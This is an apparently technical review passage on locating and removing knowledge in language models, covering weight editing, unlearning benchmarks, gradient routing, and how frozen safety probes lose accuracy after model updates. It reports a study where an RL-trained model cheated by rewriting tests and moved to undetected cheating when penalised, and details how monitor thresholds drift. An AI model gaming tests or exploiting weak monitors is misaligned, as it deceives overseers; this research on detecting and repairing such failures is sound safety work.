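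Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They looked for the signal that carries the order of the names to the name mover heads. Replacing the whole output of MLP layer 8 with its output on a prompt with the names swapped didn't reduce the model's preference for the correct name, but replacing only the component along one direction inside that layer reduced it by 46.7%. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, and without that part the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

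They also show that replacing an activation along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit like ROME. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP layer, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between tracing and editing, but it doesn't prove that every successful ROME edit works this way.

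### How much a successful edit says about location

Researchers often check where a concept is located by editing that location and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how reliable this check is. They used inference-time intervention, which makes a model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 heads of Alpaca-7B, a chat model based on Llama. Each probe learns to distinguish true answers from false ones, and the method picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

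The initial evidence for this location came from an unfair comparison. Adding the standard vectors at these heads made answers much more truthful and informative than adding such vectors at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the method computes the vectors from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so a head where the probe does badly also gets a poor vector.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the model to prefer true answers to false ones, but allowed only a change of this form in each layer:

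change to the residual stream = (a · o) × sum over the chosen heads of W_h b_h

Here o contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream, and training finds the vectors a and b_h. The edit at the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as one trained without being restricted to chosen heads. However, the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as good.

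They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the results of unrestricted training, though none of the five had an accurate probe. If that share held for the whole model, about 200 heads would pass a test that seems to identify where truthfulness is located.

The single-head restriction limits only where the edit writes. The vector b can be non-zero only for the chosen head, but a reads from all the heads in its layer, so the strength of the edit can depend on information from other heads. This helps explain why so many heads work, and it is also a reason not to treat the chosen head as the place where the model represents truth.

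The experiment covers one behaviour in one fairly small model. Wang and Veitch still conclude more generally that a successful edit at a location shows only that editing there can change the behaviour. To justify monitoring a small set of heads, one would have to show that these heads are unique, or at least necessary.

### Unlearning with a known storage region

One could object that these experiments failed because the methods for locating knowledge are poor. Comparing the regions they pick with those picked by another such method wouldn't settle this. *LACUNA* (2026), a benchmark with knowledge planted in known weights, points out that this comparison measures only whether the two methods agree.

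Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided the problem by choosing the storage region themselves. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and the invented authors from TOFU. Their units were the output weights of single MLP neurons, which they call value vectors. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the model on 90% of the TOFU questions, the ones it should keep.
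2. They picked a random 10% of all value vectors and trained only these on the remaining questions, so that everything the model learned from those questions had to go into this region.
3. They made the model unlearn those questions by changing either the same region or a different random 10%.

To compare the results fairly, they gradually mixed the weights from before and after unlearning and plotted how much the model retained against how much it forgot. The table shows the area under that curve, averaged over five runs, and a larger area is better.

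| Unlearning method | Llama, true region | Llama, other region | OLMo, true region | OLMo, other region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Lowering the answer's probability relative to the original model (NPO) | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Preferring "I don't know" | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Pushing activations towards a random direction | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

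The true region scored higher in four of the eight comparisons and lower in the other four. On a second measure (forgetting at the point where the model still had 95% of its general usefulness), the true region did better in five of the eight. None of the differences was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3). Five runs can't rule out a small advantage, but no difference in the table is larger than 0.007.

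Existing methods for choosing the region did no better than choosing it at random. With NPO on Llama, random regions scored 0.529, while the regions chosen by three localisation methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. On OLMo, random regions scored 0.582 and the chosen ones scored at most 0.542.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues also considered whether unlearning methods fail to benefit from a known location because they train only on the final output. To test this, they trained each region to make every MLP layer's output match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the facts. The other region could do this about as well as the true one.

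This is less strange than it sounds, because an MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

where m is a neuron's activation and v its value vector. Both regions were scattered over the whole network, so neurons from one region usually had neighbours from the other in the same layer. Suppose a neuron in the storage region has an activation of 1 and adds 2 units towards an invented author's name. A neighbour in the other region has an activation of 0.5 on the same question. Changing the neighbour's value vector by −4 units in that direction cancels the name exactly. If a reworded question activates the first neuron as before but the neighbour only at 0.2, then 1.2 units of the name come back.

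In the runs that changed the other region, the model stopped giving the answers even though the weights in the storage region, which had learned the facts, stayed frozen. The setup is artificial, since ordinary training updates all weights at once, but the result is a clear case of successful unlearning at a site that didn't store the knowledge.

### Choosing the region by the effect of the edit

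Qian, Hong and colleagues (September 2026) argue in *Storage Is Not Strategy* that developers should choose which weights to edit based on the unlearning method and the model's current state, rather than on where a fact is stored. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts by training either the model's own weights or a small added set called a LoRA adapter. Their localisation score identified which set stored a fact with an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But that set was the better one to edit for only 17 of 36 facts.

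Editing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, so the best place to edit wasn't random. If half of the facts were stored in each set, as the paired design suggests, always choosing the adapter would match the storage site about half the time. As with the layers in GPT-J, some places were easier to edit regardless of where the fact was stored.

Qian and colleagues instead score each group of weights by the predicted effect of the first unlearning step:

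score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (size of unspecific changes + a small constant)

They estimate these effects from gradients, without running the full edit. The best group depends strongly on the method. The groups they selected for NPO and for a simplified version of it shared only about a quarter of their members.

The evidence that the best region changes *during* unlearning is weaker. After 160 of 200 steps, their procedure swaps 1% of the selected weights and tries the new selection for 20 steps. If this helps enough, it runs the 1% swap, three larger swaps and the unchanged selection to the end, then picks the one with the best final score. In the main test on LACUNA, this raised the final score by an average of 0.165, from about 102.5, but the median gain was only 0.0025. There were six gains, six ties and no losses. Losses were impossible because the procedure could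 always keep the old selection. Several simpler methods with a fixed region still had higher average scores in the same test.

Random selection also did well on a dataset derived from TOFU. It beat seven of the nine other methods that Qian and colleagues compared with their own, and their method beat it by less than 0.01.

Trying a weak intervention first may be more useful than locating a fact more precisely. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that localisation adds little to forecasts of how an intervention on a model's activations will turn out, whereas the response to a weak trial intervention predicts the outcome well. Localisation does sometimes help. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of correcting AI agents' failures, training only the located layers clearly beat the default in all three runs on a Qwen model, but the same approach failed on Gemma, OLMo and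 Phi models.

### Overriding a fact and removing it

These results require distinguishing a *storage site*, whose weights hold the association, from an *override site*, where a weight edit can change the model's answer. A fact can have many override sites. An edit that changes the answer identifies one override site, which may or may not also be a storage site.

An override is often enough to change a model's answer, but it may leave dangerous knowledge in place and only block access to it, as Hong and colleagues found for ordinary unlearning. They also report that directly destroying the vectors that encode a concept made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts, so where a concept is stored can matter for removing it even if it doesn't matter for changing the answer.

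The strongest reply to the sceptical results is *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of choosing which components to edit. Edits to the mechanism that looks up facts worked more reliably across prompt formats, better resisted attempts to relearn the facts, and had fewer side effects. This was true for sports facts and for CounterFact, the collection from which Hase and colleagues took their 652 facts. The two findings are compatible, because Hase and colleagues measured how well an edit changes the answer, not how well it survives retraining. Whether a location is useful for editing therefore depends on what the edit has to achieve.

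### When it makes sense to say that a fact moved

Suppose a ROME edit at layer 6 works before fine-tuning and an edit at layer 12 works afterwards. The fact may not have moved, because an edit at layer 12 would probably have worked before fine-tuning too. If edits can work at more than one layer, we can't use their success or failure at one layer to determine whether the fact stayed there or moved. Researchers could compare how well edits work at every layer before and after fine-tuning, but a change would show only that the network had become easier or harder to override at certain layers, not that the fact was now stored elsewhere.

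Causal tracing doesn't give most facts a precise location before editing either. Hase and colleagues called a fact concentrated if at most three layers besides the strongest had at least half the strongest layer's tracing effect. Only 74 of their 652 facts qualified, and tracing predicted edit success no better for those. The count may be too low, because they restored five layers at a time, which spreads a single layer's effect over its neighbours. Still, if many layers contribute to a fact, training could change how much each one contributes without the fact leaving or entering any one place.

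Researchers can tell more easily whether a fact moved when they know which weights stored it. In their experiment, Lee, Hwang and colleagues knew the storage region and froze it when they edited the other region. The stored association stayed exactly where it was, although the model behaved as if it were gone.

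## Unlearning tests with knowledge planted in known weights

In an ordinary model, researchers have to estimate which weights hold a fact. They usually use an attribution method, which scores each neuron or weight by how much it seems to contribute to the answer. Agreement between two such methods doesn't show that either is right. If both give high scores to neurons that fire strongly on almost any text, they will agree on where every fact is stored but be wrong for most facts.

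Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, who created *LACUNA*, point to evidence that these methods select largely the same neurons for different memorised texts. They therefore chose the weights before the model saw the data, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues did.

### Planting the data

They started with two open OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, and trained them further on ordinary text mixed with text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The eligible weights exclude the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, each training step was

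new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

For ordinary text, the mask is 1 for every weight. For text about a person, it is 1 for the weights of that person's group and 0 for all others.

The models needed a fairly large share of the weights to memorise enough to be useful. Groups of 1% or 2% were too small for either model, and even with 5% per group they memorised less than models that could change every weight. Which weights were in a group mattered much less than how many. Groups of whole attention heads and MLP neurons worked about as well as groups of scattered single weights, and Boglioni and colleagues used the scattered weights in the end.

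The researchers then briefly fine-tuned only the last two layers to teach the models to answer questions about people. For each of four kinds of data (email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers), they selected 100 people whose data the model should forget and 100 whose data it should keep. The people to forget are in three of the six groups, so the correct weights to change are 15% of the eligible ones.

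### Which weights unlearning changed

*Localisation precision* measures whether unlearning changed the planted weights more than the others. Each weight gets a score, such as the size of its change. The precision is the AUC, the probability that a random planted weight has a higher score than a random other weight. Suppose two planted weights changed by 0.9 and 0.3, and three others changed by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The planted weight changed more in five of the six possible pairs, so the precision is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that ignores the location would score 0.5 on average.

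Boglioni and colleagues calculated several versions of the score, including one for whether a change reversed what the planting had done, and reported the highest AUC for each method. They tested three existing methods:

- AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits selected MLP layers.
- MemFlex changes modules where the gradients for the data to forget and the data to keep differ.
- SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, can change any weight.

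They compared these with OracleGrad, which is given the locations of the correct weights and changes only those. It uses gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten and ordinary training on the data to be kept. The table shows the results for email addresses.

| Method | 1B model, forgotten tokens still correct | 1B model, precision | 7B model, forgotten tokens still correct | 7B model, precision |
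| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 | 9.8% | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 |

In the larger model, MemFlex suppressed the addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad did, but its precision was no better than chance. For the other three kinds of data, no existing method scored above 0.516 in either model. OracleGrad's precision was high because it could change only the correct weights.

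SimNPO seems to have changed weights with planted data slightly more than other weights, whether it was supposed to remove that data or keep it, so even its small advantage over chance probably doesn't mean that it found the data to forget. When Boglioni and colleagues counted the weights of all six groups as correct, SimNPO's precision for email addresses in the smaller model rose to 0.519. If SimNPO changed the weights of all six groups equally, its precision for the three groups to forget should be about 0.516, almost exactly what they measured.

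A precision near chance is less surprising if we look at how gradients work. In a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient for the weight W_ij is

gradient = δ_i × x_j

where x_j is the layer's jth input and δ_i is the gradient at its ith output. Neither depends on whether this particular weight learned anything. Suppose W_11 learned an email address while W_12 was frozen, and the inputs x_1 and x_2 are both 1. A plain gradient step to unlearn the address then changes both weights by the same amount.

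The random scatter also makes the test very hard for methods that look for whole components. Every large component contains roughly the same share of planted weights, so choosing the right layer or neuron can't raise the precision much. Ordinary training may store facts less randomly. Planting the data in whole heads and neurons would have tested these methods more fairly.

### What came back after further training

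To see whether the forgotten data would return, Boglioni and colleagues repeated the question-answering training with people in neither the forget set nor the keep set. They then asked the model for each forgotten item 200 times and counted a person's data as leaked if the model gave it at least once. Many email addresses returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad.

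This looks like blocked access, because the extra training changes only the last two layers, which training on the planted data had never updated. The addresses that returned were therefore probably still encoded in earlier layers, though some may have been lucky guesses, since email addresses are more predictable than the other kinds of data and the model had 200 attempts.

OracleGrad had no advantage for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, where SimNPO was equally resistant to the attack. For licence numbers, the same people's data leaked after both methods, so some data may be hard to unlearn whichever weights one changes. The attack recovered no phone numbers from the 7B model after MemFlex, although MemFlex's precision was 0.500. The 7B model generally leaked less than the 1B model, but Boglioni and colleagues caution that their simple attack may work less well on larger models.

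SimNPO showed resistance in the 7B model, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 25 to 31 points depending on the kind of data, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. A model as damaged as SimNPO's may fail to recover an address for reasons unrelated to where the address was stored.

### Whether the location explains the difference

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its training objective and in how many weights it may change, as well as in where it changes them. The comparison lacks a control that runs OracleGrad on a random set of weights of the same size, outside all six groups. If more data came back in that control than in the targeted run, location would be the likely reason. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did include this kind of control and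 found no advantage for the true region, but they didn't test what returned after further training.

The data may also not have stayed entirely in its group's weights. Text about a person never updated any eligible weights outside that group, so the data must have entered the model through the group. But ordinary text updated all the weights at the same time, which could have changed how the rest of the network uses the group's weights. Those weights also came from a pretrained model and probably still contribute to its general abilities.

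A direct test would reset only the planted weights to their values from before the planting. If the model loses the data, but keeps it when an equal number of random weights are reset instead, the planted weights are necessary. Copying the planted values into the original model would show whether they are also sufficient. Boglioni and colleagues had the old weights and used them for some of their precision scores, but report neither test. OracleGrad's success is weaker evidence, because the planted weights might only be an override site.

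### Choosing a location during training

The masks in LACUNA are a form of *gradient routing*, a technique that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. Developers normally use it to collect a concept in a part of the network that they can later delete. Ordinary training calculates gradients backwards from the output, through every connection. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient on each connection by a number α, which can differ between training examples:

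routed gradient at v = sum over the next nodes u of α × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v

Training is ordinary when α = 1 everywhere. Setting α = 0 on a connection blocks learning from the example through that connection, but doesn't change the calculation from input to output.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters from scratch. Whenever the next word was "California", they let gradients pass through only the first entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was most closely aligned with the output vector for "California", followed by those for words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had not restricted gradients for those words. Adding a number to this entry made the model write about California. Training can therefore fix a concept direction to a coordinate that researchers choose in advance.

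Cloud and colleagues call the spread to related words *absorption*. Their explanation is that once a region has useful features for a concept, those features also reduce errors on related text that nobody routed, leaving less for the rest of the network to learn. Absorption would be useful because developers can't label every dangerous document. Filtering misses unlabelled documents, but absorption might still direct most of what the model learns from them to the chosen region.

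Their larger deletion experiment had mixed results. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss (the average prediction error) by 1.69 on texts about potentially dangerous biology and by 1.94 on general text. The researchers then trained the model on a little general text to repair it, and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. The deleted neurons evidently held some specialised knowledge, but most of the initial damage was general and easy to repair.

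In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in two ways. They masked the gradients of the weights directly, because masking gradients at the activations still lets the unwanted text update some weights outside the region. They also switched the region off while training on some of the text whose content the model should keep, so that the rest of the network learned to work without the region.

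They measured how much knowledge escapes from the region by training a small model on English and Spanish stories and then deleting the region for Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so that 144 million Spanish tokens could update the whole network. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define

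leakage = equivalent number of tokens / number of unlabelled tokens

which is about 0.007 here. With filtering, leakage would be 1 by definition. It fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these models are tiny by current standards.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method that adds a small removable module to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. A developer could then serve the same model with the virology module to vetted researchers and without it to everyone else. GRAM doesn't strictly confine what the model learns about a subject to its module. In an experiment with an 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches on a sensitive subject also updated the shared weights. Even so, removing a module had about the same effect as training a model without that subject, and GRAM performed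 much like such filtered models at sizes up to five billion parameters.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to a behaviour, cheating. They used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by rewriting the test or the problem. Their monitor detected only one of the three kinds of cheating. When they penalised that kind, the model learned to use an undetected kind in about 26% of its attempts.

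Ward and colleagues' method, *GRAFT*, freezes the original weights and trains only two added sets of neurons. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the removable set, while unflagged attempts update both. The model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of attempts before the removable set was deleted, and hardly cheated afterwards. Ward and colleagues also trained a version in which every attempt updated both sets, and it still cheated in roughly 22% of attempts after they deleted the same set. The OracleGrad experiment needed a same-sized control like this one, and the comparison is good evidence that routing determined where the model learned to cheat.

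### Whether the confinement lasts

After developers delete the region where the knowledge was confined, further training might bring the knowledge back from traces elsewhere in the network. If they train the network further before deleting the region, the knowledge might spread to the rest of the network, so that deleting the region no longer removes it.

The evidence on training after deletion is encouraging. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then trained it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps it took to predict biology as well as an ordinary model:

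| How biology was removed | Training steps to recover |
| --- | --- |
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Deleting the region chosen by gradient routing | 350 |

RMU, which pushes activations on the unwanted text towards a random direction, evidently left much of the knowledge in the model, as the earlier relearning experiments suggest. The model with the deleted region had no clear advantage over the filtered models in relearning. Its slow recovery may partly reflect slightly worse general performance. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance. In that comparison, its later recovery looked like that of the model trained without biology articles.

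Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They scored each model by comparing its loss with the learning curve of an ordinary model. A score of 0.77 means that the model predicts the removed kinds of story as well as the ordinary model did after 77% of its training. Brief training on those stories raised the score from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 for an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. This attack used only 128 stories per category, and they expect a stronger one to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

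Much less is known about training with the region still in place. Shilov and colleagues turned off the masks in their bilingual model and calculated the updates that new text would cause, but didn't train the model with them. Spanish text still produced much larger updates in the Spanish region than English text did, while the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages. Their leakage experiments did include unmasked training on Spanish, but always alongside masked training that kept sending Spanish to its region, and ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't include that masked training.

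Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback would strengthen the separation or weaken it. Until someone tests this, a developer who offers both versions of a model should delete the module before fine-tuning the public one, even though this means fine-tuning two models instead of one.

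## How well frozen safety monitors work on updated models

Gradient routing lets developers choose a concept's location in advance, but most safety monitors rely on a location that ordinary training produced. A typical monitor is a probe that reads the model's activations and flags, for example, harmful requests. Developers train the probe on one version of the model. Later they may fine-tune the model, compress it or switch to a newer release without retraining the probe. Like an out-of-date SAE dictionary, such a *frozen* probe can fail even if the model still encodes the concept clearly.

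### How a frozen probe goes wrong

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a weight vector and b is a constant. The monitor flags a text if its score reaches a threshold. Only the part of h along w affects the score, so an update that moves activations at right angles to w doesn't affect the monitor.

For a probe, the AUC is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a formula for the case where both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread:

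AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Harmless texts are centred on (−1, 0) and harmful ones on (1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe uses the first coordinate as its score and flags texts that score above 0. The centres are 2 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, so d is 2. If an update rotates the centres around the origin by an angle θ, that distance shrinks to 2 cos θ. If the update instead adds 1 to the first coordinate of every text, the distance stays the same but every score rises by 1.

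| Update | AUC | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.92 | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.89 | 19% | 81% | 81% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.76 | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Shift by 1 | 0.92 | 50% | 98% | 74% |

A probe trained on the updated model would have an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 84% in every row, so the concept is as readable as before. After the shift, developers could restore the frozen probe's accuracy without retraining it by raising its threshold from 0 to 1.

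### Quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, a June 2026 benchmark, Duan tested frozen linear probes on two small chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan trained the probes at six layers of each model, on the activation at the last token of the prompt. The four monitors detect private data, harmful requests, high-stakes requests (in synthetic examples), and unsafe prompts among similar safe ones. Duan calls the last one a refusal monitor, although its labels describe the prompts, not whether the model refuses.

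Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. The other seven used LoRA adapters for fine-tuning. One adapter taught general instruction following, one taught safe refusals, and one taught rewriting text to remove private data. Duan tested each of these both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights, which made six updates. The seventh, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

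Five probes per combination gave 2,520 tests. Before the main run, Duan defined a large drop as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC, and an unusable probe as one whose AUC fell below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits while loading (INT8, NF4) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of the weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
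| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning caused 752 of the 768 large drops. Duan suggests that quantisation does little harm because its designers try to preserve what the model computes, while nothing in fine-tuning stops the activations from moving.

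The number of independent tests is much smaller than 2,520. Merging an adapter changes the model's computation only by rounding, so the LoRA and merged rows are effectively one experiment. The five probes in each combination also share most of their training data. Duan calls QLoRA especially damaging, but that row contains only a safety adapter, whereas the LoRA rows average over three kinds of adapter, so the difference could come from what the adapters learned rather than from the quantised base.

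### Why probes for private data failed most often

The share of large drops differed about sevenfold between the monitors:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | Large drops | Unusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

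These figures include quantisation. Counting only fine-tuning, at least 82% of the tests with the private-data monitor ended in a large drop.

Part of the sevenfold difference comes from the AUC scale. If a probe's class separation d falls by 20%, the formula gives an AUC drop from 0.993 to 0.975 for the refusal monitor but from 0.848 to 0.794 for the private-data monitor, and only the second counts as large. Converting the medians in the table back into d gives a loss of about 31% for private data, 12% for harmful requests and for high stakes, and 8% for refusal. The private-data monitor was therefore more fragile even when measured by d, but the other three differed much less in d than in their rates of large drops.

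Duan offers two reasons why the private-data probes degrade. First, whether a text contains concrete personal details is a narrow property, and the model may encode it along directions that fine-tuning easily moves. Second, some of the adapters also retrained how the model handles personal data. The second reason probably explains only a little. In a smaller set of tests, the private-data probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 after each of three adapters, while an adapter trained on private data barely affected the probes for harmful requests.

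### Predicting and repairing stale probes

Testing every probe after every update takes time, so Duan checked whether the losses could be predicted before testing the updated model. The inputs included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC and how far apart the classes were in the original activations. A learned predictor counted as useful only if it beat simple averages over similar past cases. Duan scored the predictions by the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

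| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best average | Best learned predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The predictor is accurate enough to help choose which probes to test first, but not to replace the tests. Only two models were available for training it, and its advantage was smallest when predicting losses in a model it hadn't been trained on.

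The cheapest repair that Duan tried, *label-free realignment*, leaves the probe unchanged. Developers run the same unlabelled texts through the old and the new model and fit a matrix A that turns each new activation into the corresponding old one. From then on, the monitor computes

score = w·(A h_new) + b

In the two-dimensional example, A would rotate the activations back by 30 or 60 degrees. Duan applied this realignment to 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. After realignment, the private-data probes had an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmful-request probes had an AUC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the repair depends on matching each text with itself before and after the update.

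A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, so the AUC figures are better evidence than the 111 successes. Duan had planned to try more demanding repairs next: adjusting the scores, training a new output layer on a few labelled examples, and retraining the whole probe with labels. Realignment always met the criterion, so Duan didn't need them, and the benchmark doesn't rank them. In a separate check on 42 cases, probes retrained with labels recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so in most of these cases the concept had drifted but was still readable.

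Drift doesn't always explain the whole loss in a probe's performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at every checkpoint still fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, and the rest suggests that the information itself had become harder to read with a linear probe.

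### When only the threshold is wrong

Duan judged repairs by AUC, which can't detect an equal shift in all scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for such shifts in 16 public updates, such as the step from a base model to its chat version. They set the threshold of each harmful-request probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same prompts through the updated model. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the probe flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts after the update. In another, it flagged about 95% fewer. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, and by Duan's criteria none of the probes was stale.

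The share of harmless prompts that the probe wrongly flagged rose most between the Mistral 7B base model and its chat version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. Missing harmful prompts is more dangerous. Between two releases of the Mistral chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, although its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explain most of this. If those scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies about 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If an update raises the average by 0.5 standard deviations and widens the spread by 30%, the threshold is (2.33 − 0.5)/1.3 = 1.41 standard deviations above the new average, and the monitor flags 8% of harmless prompts. If only the average had changed, it would flag 3.4%. In 57 of 63 tests, Shire and Kim came within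 a factor of 1.5 of the actual change by rescaling the old scores with the average and spread measured after the update.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine comparisons. Most of those went from a base model to a chat model prompted without the usual chat format. In the other nine comparisons, which mostly started from chat models and used the chat format, three thresholds failed. The study can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the kind of update, because both changed together.

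Shire and Kim reset the threshold after each update by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the share of harmless prompts flagged to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore detection, because the updated model may separate harmful and harmless prompts less well at that threshold. For the Mistral update with the largest increase, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% originally.

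Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. The share was still off from the target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map, and in 13 of the 27 with a pure rotation. A developer who realigns a probe therefore still has to check the threshold.

A threshold can also become wrong when the model stays the same and the inputs change. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test collection, but with the same models, those thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) warns that drift in legitimate user behaviour changes the real rate of false alarms at every threshold. To tell the causes apart, developers can run the same prompts through both versions of the model, since any difference must come from the update. They can also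 run old and new user requests through one version to isolate the effect of the changed inputs.

### Why some studies find almost no loss

Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. However, the probes' AUC, between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

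The angle of rotation alone is a poor guide to whether a frozen probe still works. By the simple formula, a rotation of 30 degrees would leave 87% of the class separation, but on the reasoning models, whose directions had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, the frozen probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation available to a new probe. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't reduce the separation the probe measures. The reasoning models also separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models, which made up for some of the loss.

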